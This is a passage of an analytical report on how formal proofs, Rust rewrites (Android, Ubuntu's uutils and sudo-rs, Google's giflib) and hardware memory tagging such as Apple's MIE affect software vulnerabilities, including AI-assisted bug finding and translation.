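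Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, sells cryptographic audits and released a competitor to one of Cryspen's libraries in May, so it is not neutral. However, the errors are in public source code, where anyone can check them. Bhargavan's defence holds for the running code in the three modules but not for the documentation, since a proof that nobody runs gives users no assurance. Cryspen now promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release that fixes bugs.

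### What a proof is worth when attackers go around it

In these cases, nobody found a flaw in proved code that broke the proved property while all the assumptions held. Supporters of verification can fairly point to this, but it is partly true by definition, because a valid proof rules out such a flaw. Better evidence for verification is that kinds of flaw common in unverified programs disappeared, as they did from the middle stages of CompCert.

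Fonseca and colleagues explain that this should happen because a proved component misbehaves only if its developers make one mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the tools. The ML-KEM errors in libcrux were in the specification alone. This protection is weaker if the same person or AI model writes both the code and the specification, since one misunderstanding can then produce both mistakes.

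A critic can accept all this and still point out that attackers will go where there is no proof. Take again the invented system with 100 flaws, where an attacker has a 5% chance of reaching each one before the defenders do. Proofs would have to remove 87 of them before the attacker's chance of getting at least one fell below half:

1 − 0.95¹³ ≈ 0.49

If the attacker then stops searching the proved code and spends the time on the other 13 flaws, the chance of reaching each one might double to 10%. The overall chance would rise to

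1 − 0.90¹³ ≈ 0.75

Defenders can shift their effort to the unproved parts too, and they usually know exactly which parts those are. In the three distributed systems, the components where the bugs occurred typically had only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for those components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An AI model can search the 1,800 unverified lines around HACL* far more thoroughly than it could search the whole library. A proof therefore helps most when little code remains outside it and the owners keep searching that code, but it helps little when the unproved part is as large as the storage and management code in the unverified systems.

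Which part the developers leave unproved also matters. In lean-zip and Verdi, unproved code handled outside data first, so an attacker could reach it directly. By contrast, the HACMS researchers proved that the quadcopter's software drops malformed messages. A proof about lean-zip's archive-reading code would probably improve security more than another theorem about compression.

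## Android's move to Rust

Changing the programming language takes less work than a proof and can cover far more code. Android, Google's operating system for phones, has the largest public record of such a change. It contained about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025.

### How Rust prevents memory errors

A program requests and releases memory as it runs. In C and C++, the programmer has to make sure that no part of the program uses a piece of memory after another part has released it. If the program does, an error called a use-after-free, it reads or changes whatever data is now stored there, and an attacker may have chosen that data.

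In Rust, each value belongs to one variable, its owner, and the program frees the value's memory when the owner goes out of use. Other parts of the program can borrow the value through a reference, which is in effect its address. The compiler enforces two rules about borrowing. A reference may not outlast the value it points to, and the program may not change a value while another reference to it is still in use. This short program breaks the second rule:

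```rust
let mut guests = vec!["Ada", "Ben"];
let first = &guests[0];
guests.push("Cleo");
println!("{first}");
```

The first line makes a list of two guests, the second stores a reference to the first entry as `first`, and the third adds another name. If the list has no room left, the program copies it to a larger block of memory and frees the old block. `first` then points to freed memory, which the last line would read. An equivalent C++ program compiles, and it may pass every test in which the list has room. Rust's compiler rejects the program whether or not the list would move. Without the last line, it accepts the program because nothing uses `first` after the change.

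The compiler often cannot determine in advance whether a position such as `guests[7]` exists, so Rust checks positions while the program runs and stops the program if one is out of range. An attacker may still be able to crash the program, but not make it write out of bounds.

Some necessary code, such as code that controls hardware or calls a C library, cannot follow these rules, so programmers mark it as unsafe. According to *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, by Cook, Delmas and colleagues, unsafe code can perform five extra operations that the compiler does not check for memory safety. These include following a raw pointer, which is a bare memory address that may no longer be valid, and calling a function that is itself marked unsafe. The compiler's other checks still apply. The programmer takes responsibility for the unchecked operations, usually with a comment explaining why the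 code is correct.

Careful programmers wrap a few unsafe lines in an ordinary function that no caller should be able to misuse. If they make a mistake, a caller written entirely in safe Rust can cause a memory error. Every piece of unsafe code is therefore part of the program's trusted computing base, along with the compiler.

### What Google reports

Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In November 2025, Vander Stoep reported that they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time, down from more than 70% in 2019. Google does not appear to have published figures for 2026, so the data end just before AI models began to find flaws in bulk.

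Google had found one memory-safety vulnerability in the 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with Vander Stoep's historical figure of about 1,000 for Android's C and C++. These figures imply a 5,000-fold reduction, but Vander Stoep claims only a "more than 1000x reduction". This is about the right allowance for chance, because a single find is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.95 per million lines at 95% confidence, which would be a reduction of just over 1,000-fold.

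Google also compared Rust and C++ changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of Android developers. The Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Among medium and large changes, developers rolled back Rust ones about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

Rust's lower rollback rate is relevant to the reset claim. Developers roll back a change when it breaks something, and most such breakages have nothing to do with security. The lower rate therefore suggests that Rust changes also contain fewer mistakes of other kinds, and that programmers aren't replacing memory errors with logic flaws. But the comparison may overstate Rust's advantage. Much of Android's Rust is in new components, while C++ changes more often alter old, tangled code, where changes in any language are more likely to break something.

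### Leaving old code to age

Google got these results without rewriting Android. Its developers write new code in memory-safe languages and leave the old C and C++ in place, apart from exceptions such as the image library giflib. In the *a*/*r* model, this policy lowers *a* for memory errors and relies on *r* to reduce the number already in the old code.

The published counts allow a rough check. Suppose that in 2019 Android's developers were adding and fixing 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities a year, and that *a* then dropped at once to a lower value a′. Five years later, the yearly number of fixes would be

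a′ + (223 − a′) · e^(−5r)

If *r* is 0.4, as Google's simulation implies, the result is below 50 only if a′ is below 23, a drop of about 90%. Even if defenders found every flaw immediately, *a* would have to fall by 78%.

Rust can't explain all of the drop in memory errors. Google's Android developers added very little Rust before 2023 and didn't add about as much Rust as C++ until 2024, yet the share of memory errors had already dropped below 70% by 2022. New code in Java and Kotlin, which are also memory-safe, and better testing of the old C++ probably helped. The count would also fall if fewer people were looking for memory errors.

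The policy leaves a great deal of C in use. Android's kernel is Linux, and version 6.12 is the first Android kernel with Rust support and a production Rust driver. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes an AI search of the Linux kernel by Microsoft's FORGE Lab that led to 59 bug reports, 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. The researchers also demonstrated eight attacks in which a user with limited rights took full control of the machine. Some of these flaws may not affect phones, which do not use all of the kernel's code, but phones will depend on old C for years. AI search makes that code safer only once the fixes reach users, and many phones get updates late or not at all.

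### Testing the thousandfold claim

Android's Rust is much younger than its C++, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If the average line is two years old and *r* is 0.4, defenders would already have found 55% of the flaws. At a tenth of that rate, they would have found only 8%, and correcting for this would reduce a thousandfold advantage to about 77-fold, which is still very large.

The figure for C and C++ is a bigger problem. Vander Stoep does not explain which code or years it covers, and it is far higher than some other measurements. Compared with the OpenBSD rates of 8.6 and 33 vulnerabilities per million lines, Android's Rust would have 43 or 165 times fewer flaws per line, not 1,000 times fewer. Vulnerability density depends on how hard people search as well as on the quality of the code. The OpenBSD study counted only publicly reported flaws, while Google also knows about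 those its own staff found. Media libraries and drivers may also attract more attackers than most of OpenBSD does.

Differences in reporting, however, raise Rust's CVE count relative to C's. In *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, Kobzol (2026) objects to comparing raw CVE counts between these languages because their users treat possible memory errors differently. Rust developers consider a library flawed if safe code could cause a memory error by misusing it, even if no known program does. C programmers expect many functions to fail when called incorrectly, and they usually blame the caller. Some Rust CVEs therefore describe problems that a C project would never have reported.

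The falling share of memory errors does not show whether Android's total number of vulnerabilities fell. Memory errors made up more than 70% of the total in 2019, so Android had at most 95 other vulnerabilities that year. In 2025 other vulnerabilities outnumbered memory errors by more than four to one, but Vander Stoep gives no count for either. If there were 24 or more memory errors in 2025, other vulnerabilities must have increased since 2019. That increase could have happened because Android grew or because researchers moved on to other kinds of flaw, but it would weaken the case that Rust made Android safer overall. Google could settle the question by publishing both counts for every year, along with the amount of code.

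Google is also evaluating its own decision to adopt Rust. Outsiders can compare its vulnerability counts with Android's public security bulletins, but they cannot check the review and rollback figures. The size of Rust's advantage is therefore uncertain. The evidence that Rust code has far fewer memory errors than C++ code is much stronger, because no plausible correction for the age of the code or how hard people searched for bugs removes the gap.

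### A near miss in an image library

The one vulnerability Google found was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in CrabbyAVIF, a Rust library that reads AVIF images. Google assigned it the identifier CVE-2025-48530 so that the fix would get high priority and staff could track it through every release.

Attackers could not have exploited the flaw on phones that use Scudo, Android's default memory allocator, which hands out blocks of memory to programs. Scudo puts an inaccessible area on each side of a large block, so a program that writes past the end of the block crashes before it can damage anything else. Such a crash helped Google find the flaw, but the crash report did not show that an overflow was the cause, which slowed the engineers down. Google has since corrected the reports.

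Not every Android phone uses the Scudo allocator, and Google is still working with manufacturers to make it compulsory. Until then, Google will keep issuing CVEs for flaws that Scudo would block. Rust and Scudo work well together because they fail in different ways. Rust keeps the number of overflows low, and Scudo makes many of the remaining ones useless to an attacker.

About 4% of Android's Rust, or some 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If these lines were as flawed as Google's C and C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but Google had found one. Vander Stoep suggests the number is so low because most of the compiler's checks still apply, developers can review each unsafe block largely on its own, and they know these blocks need extra care. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a time when people and fuzzers did most of the searching for vulnerabilities.

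### AI search beneath Rust's guarantee

AI models have since found flaws in the unsafe code of other memory-safe software. In April 2026 Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had found one in a virtual machine monitor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. Cloud providers depend on these monitors to separate customers who may be hostile to one another. The researchers described the monitor as memory-safe and in commercial use, but did not name it because its developers had not yet patched the flaw.

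The flaw let a hostile virtual machine write outside its permitted area, into the monitor's memory. An attacker could easily crash the monitor this way. Mythos Preview failed to turn the flaw into a working break-in, although Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to combine it with other flaws.

Virtual machine monitors, drivers and other programs that work directly with hardware cannot avoid unsafe operations, because they have to use raw memory addresses. In these programs, the code that keeps attackers out is often the code that Rust checks least. A low average density of flaws can therefore be misleading, since one flaw in that code may matter more than several flaws elsewhere.

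*Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) reports that FORGE Lab's AI system, Hyenas, found several memory-safety flaws in `core` and `std`, parts of the standard library that nearly every Rust program uses. Some of the flaws let a program with no unsafe code of its own cause undefined behaviour, after which Rust guarantees nothing about what the program does.

Bae sorts the flaws into three patterns, each involving a wrong assumption by the programmer who wrote the unsafe code. In the first, the programmer assumed that a piece of code would never panic, Rust's term for stopping on an error. A panic at the wrong moment can leave data half changed, and the program's clean-up code may then act on that data. In the second, the programmer assumed that code supplied by the library's user, such as a rule for comparing two items, would give correct answers. In the third, the programmer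 assumed that the operating system or something else outside Rust would behave as expected. Bae regards the first two patterns as familiar but still hard to avoid, and thinks AI search has now made flaws of the third kind practical to find.

As a student, Bae had helped build Rudra, a conventional program analyser presented in 2021. Georgia Tech says it found 264 previously unknown memory-safety bugs in 43,000 Rust packages, including two in the standard library. Bugs matching the first two patterns were still turning up five years later, which suggests that neither Rudra nor human review had found them all.

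The table sets each result against the amount of code involved.

| Code | Memory-safety flaws | Amount of code |
|---|---|---|
| Android's Rust | 1, fixed before release | 5 million lines, about 200,000 of them unsafe |
| Virtual machine monitor | 1 | Not public |
| Standard library, FORGE Lab's search | "Several" | About 34,000 functions, 10,500 of them unsafe or with unsafe code inside |
| Public Rust packages, Rudra's search | 264 | 43,000 packages |

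If "several" meant ten, FORGE Lab would have found about one flaw for every thousand functions that involve unsafe code. Cook and colleagues counted more broadly and found more than 74 reports in three years of places where safe code could cause undefined behaviour. Only 18 flaws in the standard library's history have CVEs. These numbers are small for code of this size, but a flaw in the standard library can affect many programs at once.

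The Rust compiler has flaws too. In October 2026 someone reported that it had, for 11 years, accepted some programs written in safe Rust that read freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) reports that the Rust project gave the problem high priority but said only deliberately malicious code would exploit it. In December Anthropic described another compiler flaw, more than seven years old. The company had asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is sound, and each place where the proof failed pointed to a possible bug. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude produced dozens of counterexamples.

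These compiler flaws are less dangerous for most users than they sound. An attacker who can only send data to an ordinary Rust program can't use them unless the program's source contains the unusual pattern, which programmers rarely write by accident. The danger is greater for a service that runs strangers' Rust code and relies on the compiler to contain it. A project that accepts code from outsiders and reviews only the parts marked unsafe is also at greater risk, since someone could hide a memory error in code that looks safe.

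### Proving the standard library safe

In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, started a contest to prove that Rust's standard library has no undefined behaviour. They divided the work into challenges with cash prizes. At least 21 outside contributors have submitted more than 450 changes.

Contributors first wrote the proofs by hand, usually starting from a contract, which states what a function requires from its caller and what it guarantees in return. They produced 725 proof set-ups for Kani, the main checking tool, and more than 50 proofs in another tool, VeriFast. By October 2025, progress on new contracts had levelled off with most of the library still uncovered, according to the Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering*. The Kani team then built Autoharness,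 a program that prepares the checks automatically.

Autoharness calls a function with a symbol that stands for every possible input, where an ordinary test might use a single value such as 5. Kani then follows each path through the function to see whether any leads to a forbidden memory access. Kani repeats loops up to a set limit and reports a failure if the limit is too low to cover them.

By March 2026 Autoharness had prepared checks for 16,748 functions, and 11,970 of them, about 35% of the library, had passed. Most of those that passed were safe functions. Only 806 of about 7,500 unsafe functions passed, and 622 of those had no contract, so their passing may mean only that Kani does not check for the kind of error they could cause. Cook and colleagues count 989 functions, 3% of the library, with a proof against a contract.

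The contest had found no unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, which Cook and colleagues took as a sign that existing tests worked well. FORGE Lab's results make that explanation less convincing. A likelier one is that the proofs mostly cover different code from the code that contains the flaws. Of the 17,207 functions that Autoharness skipped, 9,635 were generic functions, which work with many types of data and often call code that the user supplies. Bae's second pattern probably occurs mainly in functions like these. Kani also needs a model of any outside function that the library calls, and many of those models do not exist yet, so it could miss flaws that fit the third pattern.

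A function that passes may still have a memory error, because Kani does not detect data races, in which two threads use the same memory at once without coordination, or violations of Rust's rules on when two pointers may refer to the same data. Nobody has proved Kani itself correct. The project does rerun every proof whenever its copy of the library changes, which would have caught the skipped modules in libcrux. But it updates that copy from the official library only periodically, so a new flaw could reach users before any proof fails.

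The VeriFast proof of the library's linked list is much stronger. A linked list stores each item with pointers to its neighbours, which makes memory errors easy to introduce. The proof covers 19 functions directly and shows that almost no caller written in safe Rust can make them cause undefined behaviour, however long the list is. The main exception is that VeriFast does not fully check the rules on shared pointers. Such proofs need experts. Vectors, text strings and the types that threads share still have only partial proofs or none. Cook and colleagues estimate that supporting generic functions and pointer arguments would let Autoharness check 78% of the functions it skipped.

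## Rust rewrites of established tools and libraries

Android's developers mostly left their old code alone and wrote new code in Rust. Replacing a program that already works is riskier, because people and other programs rely on its behaviour, including parts that nobody documented. The best evidence for the reset claim comes from these replacements.

### Ubuntu's new command-line tools

Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, switched two sets of basic tools to Rust in release 25.10, in October 2025. The GNU core utilities, or coreutils, are small C programs for jobs such as copying, sorting, moving and deleting files. Ubuntu replaced most of them with a Rust rewrite called uutils. It also switched from sudo, which lets an authorised user run a command with administrator rights, to a Rust rewrite called sudo-rs. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, wanted people to try the new tools before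 the April 2026 release, 26.04, which it will support for years.

Within weeks, some machines running Ubuntu 25.10 had stopped checking for updates automatically. The Rust version of `date` accepted the option for showing when a file was last changed, but ignored it and returned the current time, so the script that schedules update checks got the wrong time. The bug was not itself a vulnerability, but those machines no longer received security fixes for other software unless someone updated them by hand.

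In November 2025 the sudo-rs project published two security advisories. One flaw could show part of a typed password on the screen. The other, which affected only some configurations, could let a user skip a password check because sudo-rs had recorded the wrong account as having logged in. The original sudo records the right account, and its manual explains the rule, so the sudo-rs developers could have learned it there.

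The core utilities had many more problems. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* explains that Canonical's reviewers found "serious concerns" early on, so the company hired the security firm Zellic to audit the tools. Zellic examined the most sensitive ones in December 2025 and January 2026 and reported 73 issues, then examined the rest in February and March and reported 40 more. It wrote 30 of the fixes itself. *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (Coopersmith, 2026) reports that Zellic rated seven of the first 73 issues critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low. Canonical assigned CVEs to 44 of the 113 issues. The audit began about two months after the tools became the default, so users of Ubuntu 25.10 were running them unaudited.

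Ubuntu 26.04 included a newer version of uutils with most of the fixes, but kept the GNU versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm`, which copy, move and delete files. Eight flaws in the Rust versions were still open on 22 April. Ubuntu aimed to use only the Rust tools in 26.10. It still let users switch back to the GNU tools.

A fully updated copy of 26.04 also lacked fixes for three of the published flaws, which Funk (2026) demonstrated on 1 May in *uutils coreutils CVEs*. Funk helps develop GNU coreutils and admitted to perhaps overestimating how much the flaws matter.

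### Lost protections and new mistakes

The CVE list that Funk reproduces often compares the Rust tool with GNU's, which makes it possible to separate old lessons from new mistakes. In at least nine of the 44 cases, GNU's tool handles the same situation correctly. The table gives examples.

| Flaw in the Rust tool | What GNU's tool does | Type |
|---|---|---|
| `nohup` lets other users read saved output | Restricts the file to its owner, as the POSIX standard requires | Lost protection |
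| `tail` can reveal a protected file | Stops reading | Lost protection |
| `cp` can leave special privileges on a copy that has the wrong owner | Clears them | Lost protection |
| `sort` crashes on some file names | Treats names as raw bytes | New mistake |
| `comm` corrupts some of the text it compares | Treats text as raw bytes | New mistake |

Rust's usual text type caused the flaws in the last two rows. It holds only valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text, but a file name on Linux can contain almost any bytes. C doesn't require text to be valid UTF-8, so GNU's developers never had this problem. Rust has a separate type for file names, which the programmers should have used. At least four of the CVEs involve this confusion, so switching to Rust made this kind of flaw easier to introduce even as it removed another.

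At least 11 of the CVEs are race conditions. A tool looks up a file by name, perhaps to check who owns it, and later uses the name again. In between, another user may have put a different file there. Rust's compiler prevents certain races between threads of one program, but it can't stop other programs from changing files. Programmers avoid these flaws by opening the file once and working with that open file, or by setting its permissions in the same step that creates it. GNU's `mkfifo` sets permissions in that step, but the Rust version did not.

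Endler points out in *44 CVEs in uutils* that experienced people wrote this code and that neither Rust's compiler nor its usual checking tools caught any of the 44 flaws. This is weak evidence about the compiler's value, since errors it catches never reach a released program. The comparison with GNU is also uneven, because Zellic audited only the Rust tools. An equally thorough audit of the C versions might also have found new flaws.

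Rewriting can also enlarge the trusted computing base. A reader commenting on Ubuntu's update counted 523 packages in the file that lists what uutils is built from. Some are probably used only for testing or on other operating systems, but an attacker who put malicious code in one of the rest could reach every machine that uses the tools. Zellic's audit did not cover the build process or packaging. An Ubuntu developer replied to the comment that the distribution's new tracking system identifies packages with known vulnerabilities, but cannot detect unknown ones.

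### Were the removed memory errors worse?

The memory errors that Rust removed from the core utilities were few and fairly mild. AMD's list of coreutils CVEs includes a flaw in GNU's `sort` that could crash the program or leak data, with a severity score of 4.4 out of 10. Another, a buffer overflow in `split` that GNU's developers fixed in 2024, scored 5.5. The flaws in the Rust tools vary widely in severity. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026) scores a missing protection on systems other than Linux at 3.6, while a flaw in `chroot`, which confines a program to part of the disk, could give an attacker full control of the machine. To exploit most of the serious flaws, an attacker must already be able to write files on the machine.

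On this evidence, users of the Rust core utilities were worse off at first. The auditors and developers then fixed most of the flaws within months, much as the *a*/*r* model predicts for software that starts out poor and is searched intensely. But the lasting benefit is small, because GNU's tools had few memory errors to remove.

The case for replacing sudo is stronger. In January 2021 the security company Qualys disclosed a memory error that had been in sudo since 2011 and let anyone with an account on a machine become its administrator. Neither of the two sudo-rs advisories describes a flaw nearly as serious. The rewrite also let the sudo-rs developers leave out some features. In June 2025 sudo's maintainers fixed a critical logic flaw in a rarely used option that sudo-rs had never included.

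### Google's translation of giflib

Google's engineers had a simpler task with giflib, an old C library for reading GIF images. *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞* (何, 2026) describes how Bastian Kersting and Max Hils used Google's Gemini model to translate the library's roughly 3,000 lines into equivalent Rust. They kept the names and definitions that other programs use to call giflib, so those programs would not need to change.

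People still had to correct the first output, especially where Rust code exchanges data with C. A C function may receive a pointer with no indication of who should free the memory or how long it stays valid. The model had to infer this from the surrounding code, and the Rust compiler cannot check what the C side does.

The engineers then tested the two versions against each other, a method called differential testing. For each input *x*, they ran both programs and checked whether

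C(x) = R(x)

where C is the old version and R the new one. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong, and someone has to decide which. Where they differed, Gemini proposed repairs and the engineers ran the comparison again. In the end, the two versions produced identical images, bit for bit, from more than 30 million real GIF files.

Real files are mostly well formed, so the engineers also ran a fuzzer for six days, making 200 million attempts. It exposed two faults in the original C code. One was in an unusual case when unpacking compressed image data. The other was an out-of-bounds write that an earlier patch had introduced. Outside researchers later reported the out-of-bounds write as CVE-2026-26740, but by then Google was already using the Rust version, which did not have it.

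The new library ran about as fast as the old one. Google then stopped decoding GIFs in sandboxes, which are restricted environments, and this shortened the longest delays. Removing the sandboxes makes sense if they were there only because of memory errors, but giflib still has to handle raw pointers from C programs, and a mistake in that code could do more damage without a sandbox as a second barrier. Google's one known memory-safety vulnerability in Android's Rust was in the unsafe code of another image library.

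InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) stresses that AI-assisted translations from C to Rust need continuing human oversight. Google has published the result as giflib-rs, so outsiders can test it.

### Keeping protections that nobody wrote down

Gemini could read every check in giflib's old code, but the uutils project forbids contributions based on GNU's source, because GNU's licence would then apply to the Rust tools as well. The uutils developers instead worked from manuals, GNU's tests and observation of how the programs behaved. A programmer who works this way sees what a tool does in ordinary use but may miss a precaution that matters only when someone attacks it.

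Nyffenegger's essay for PentesterLab (2026) gives another example, url-parse, a small JavaScript package that splits web addresses into their parts. Its makers offered it as a lighter alternative to existing parsers, and people downloaded it millions of times a week. It then received six CVEs in under two years, all for odd addresses that older parsers already handled correctly.

Nyffenegger proposes turning the original software's past CVEs into tests. This would have helped url-parse's developers only if they had looked at other parsers' past CVEs. It would have helped uutils less, because GNU coreutils has few CVEs. Its developers avoided many problems or fixed them without publishing an advisory. For a program like that, ordinary bug reports and the comments in old changes may be better sources of tests, and an AI model can read thousands of them.

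Differential testing doesn't depend on such records, but it suits some programs better than others. Giflib turns a file into an image, and the same file should always give the same image. The result of `cp` also depends on permissions, the type of disk and what other programs are doing. Running both versions of the core utilities side by side could have revealed the wrong permissions in `nohup` and the crashes in `sort`. It would have missed most of the races, because both versions give the same result when nobody interferes. All eight flaws that made Ubuntu keep GNU's `cp`, `mv` and `rm` were races.

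The test also has to include the code where the bug arises. Runtime Verification, a company that sells verification work, compared a parser from the Linux kernel with its own Rust rewrite. The original had a known memory error, caused by a mismatch between the step that reserves memory and the step that fills it. The engineers therefore copied both steps exactly. If they had simplified the first step, they would have been "proving the absence of a bug that cannot occur". They also labelled every place where the Rust deliberately differed from the C, so a reviewer could check each difference.

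Ubuntu's staged release exposed problems that testing had missed, but people who used 25.10 were affected by them. The audit would have protected those users better if it had come before that release. Keeping the GNU tools available was the most useful precaution, because it let Canonical ship most of the Rust tools in 26.04 while using the GNU versions of the three that still had unfixed race conditions.

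### AI search for logic flaws

Automatic search has been much better at finding memory errors than logic flaws. A fuzzer needs some way to recognise that the program has done something wrong, and a crash is a good signal of a memory error. But when `nohup` saves a file that everyone can read, nothing crashes, and only someone who knows the file should be private can recognise the flaw.

*Antaeus* (2026), which presents an AI system for finding logic vulnerabilities across whole projects, describes earlier tools that tried to infer the rules from the code. Some looked for code that broke a pattern the rest of the program followed. Others compared similar functions and reported any that lacked a security check the rest had. Neither approach works when a rule applies in only one place, and writing the rules by hand takes too much effort to repeat for every project.

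Language models can use documentation, names and comments to guess what a program is supposed to do. In earlier work, Anthropic had an agent infer properties that a function should have, such as that sorting a list twice gives the same result as sorting it once, and then write tests for them. The agent found hundreds of possible bugs in popular Python libraries such as NumPy and Pandas, and people reviewed them before reporting any. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) starts from past bugs instead, and has agents look for places where the same underlying mistake might appear in a different form.

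In Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2 December 2026), Marius Fleischer and three colleagues tested four ways of using language models to find logic flaws, both on historical cases and in a search for unknown ones. The simplest methods worked best. If that result holds more widely, both defenders and attackers can search for logic flaws without building special tools for each program.

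Drescher (2026), in *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?*, expects attention to move to logic flaws as memory-safe languages spread. A team that has rewritten a program can look for these flaws by comparing the new version's behavior with the old one's, which the developers of a program with no predecessor can't do. Any unexplained difference is a possible logic flaw, and a model can help decide which version is right. But comparison won't reveal a flaw that was copied from the old version, so someone still has to check the rules the program follows for errors.

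*Agentic Fuzzing* cites the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, who found that its vulnerabilities usually begin as logic errors that an attacker can then turn into memory corruption. Rewriting V8 in Rust would not remove these flaws, because V8 generates machine code while it runs, and the Rust compiler does not check that code.

### What would it cost to rewrite 100 million lines?

The Great Refactor is Bradley and Sastry's proposal for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It would create an organisation to rewrite what the institute calls "widely used, under-resourced libraries" that have caused severe vulnerabilities in the past. The budget is $100 million for 100 million lines, or $1 a line.

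The translation itself should cost much less than that. The more recent AI rewrite of curl reportedly cost $8,600 for 185,000 lines of C, or about five cents a line. At that rate, the whole programme would cost $4.6 million. But curl came with thousands of tests and excellent documentation, and under-resourced libraries often have neither. Someone would have to write those tests before anyone could trust the translations.

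Most of the money would therefore go on checking, and small libraries would be the hardest to fit into the budget. At $1 a line, giflib would get $3,000, which would pay for less than a week of an engineer's time at $200,000 a year. Google put two engineers on it, collected 30 million files and ran a fuzzer for six days. Sharing test tools between libraries would lower the average cost, and large libraries would have more to spend. But a dollar a line looks too low for the level of checking that giflib received, unless AI can take over most of the engineers' work too.

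The benefit also varies more between projects than the proposal's 70% figure for memory errors suggests. Stenberg counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl in 2026 up to mid-November. A memory-safe language would probably have prevented 14 of them (17%). By that count, a Rust version that kept curl's logic but introduced more than 14 new vulnerabilities would have had more that year than the original. Memory errors made up a larger share of curl's serious flaws in earlier years, so they may deserve more weight than a simple count gives them. But a library's past record can be a poor guide to what a rewrite would prevent now.

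Getting the Rust versions adopted may be harder still. While AI agents spent a little over three weeks converting curl, its developers fixed more than 200 bugs in the original, and none of those fixes are in the Rust versions. The curl project makes about 11 changes a day, which any copy would have to follow. Stenberg does not believe in rewrites into any language, so the copies would need their own maintainers and users. This problem doesn't arise when a project's own developers do the rewrite, as with Bun (2026), a tool for running JavaScript that Anthropic owns. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of its move to Rust from Zig, which, like C, doesn't enforce memory safety.

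The neglected libraries IFP has in mind change more slowly than curl, so a Rust version could keep up more easily. But they also have fewer people to maintain it. If the old version stays in use, someone must fix every shared logic flaw in both versions. In giflib's case, Google's own systems were safe when outside researchers reported CVE-2026-26740, but everyone still using the C library needed a patch.

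## Memory protection built into chips: Apple's MIE and CHERI

A rewrite such as Google's Rust version of giflib protects only the programs that switch to it. A change to the processor can protect old C and C++ code as it stands, by stopping any program that attempts a forbidden memory access. Apple has built this kind of protection, called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), into its newest phones and laptops. CHERI, which the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010, gives stronger guarantees but still runs mostly on experimental chips.

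### How memory tags work

MIE builds on the Memory Tagging Extension (MTE), which the chip designer Arm published in 2019 to help developers find bugs. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (Meignan--Masson, Fink and colleagues, 2026) explains how MTE works. The processor divides memory into 16-byte pieces and stores a four-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15, for each piece. Every pointer also carries a tag, in bits that the address doesn't need. At each access, the processor compares the two tags and reports an error if they differ.

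Suppose a program asks for two blocks of memory. The allocator gives the first block tag 5 and its neighbour tag 11. If a write runs past the end of the first block into the second, its pointer still has tag 5, which doesn't match 11, so the processor stops it. When the program frees the first block, the allocator gives that memory a new tag, say 9, and an old pointer with tag 5 no longer works. Tags can therefore catch both buffer overflows and use-after-free errors.

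An overflow into the next block always fails if the allocator never gives neighbours the same tag. Other errors depend on chance. When a faulty pointer lands on a block with a random tag, the tags match one time in 16, or 6.25%. Two independent matches happen one time in 256. An attacker who could keep trying would have a better than even chance of a match within 11 attempts:

1 − (15/16)¹¹ ≈ 0.51

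But each failure crashes the program and leaves a record, and a failure in the kernel usually crashes the whole machine. Even a single crash is a serious risk for an attacker trying to stay hidden on one particular computer.

These odds hold only while the tags stay secret. Researchers have shown that tags on Google's Pixel phones can leak through speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed. Spectre exploited the same behavior.

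### Apple's design and its own tests

Apple announced MIE in September 2025 after five years of work. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, Arm's original memory-tagging design was too weak to use against attackers. It could be set to report errors late, giving an attack time to continue, and it didn't check accesses to untagged memory. Apple worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022, and built processors that check tags immediately.

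Besides tagging memory, MIE uses allocators that keep different types of data on separate pages, so an error involving one type is less likely to damage another. A page on an iPhone is 16 kilobytes, too large to separate small blocks of the same type, so Apple uses tags for those. To keep the tags secret, Apple designed the processor so that their values cannot influence speculative execution. It also limited what one variant of Spectre can reveal, and estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more such leaks for a reliable exploit.

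MIE protects the kernel and more than 70 system processes by default, and developers can turn it on for their own apps. Google, by contrast, had offered memory tagging on Android only to people who opted in to a programme for users at high risk. Apple called MIE "the most significant upgrade to memory safety" in the history of consumer operating systems.

Apple's attack team worked on the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype chips. The team tried to rebuild exploit chains that attackers had used against real iPhones. An exploit chain combines several flaws to take over a device. Apple published results for six chains. MIE blocked every chain, and the team could not repair any by swapping in other flaws. The team also tried recent vulnerabilities that seemed especially likely to get past MIE, with the same result.

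The testers knew the design and had years to attack it, which makes this better evidence than a short trial by outsiders. But Apple was judging its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the work from the published summary. Apple acknowledged that some flaws, which it called "extremely rare", survive MIE. An example is an overflow that stays inside one block, where every byte has the same tag. Apple's stated aim was to make spyware "immensely more expensive" to develop and maintain.

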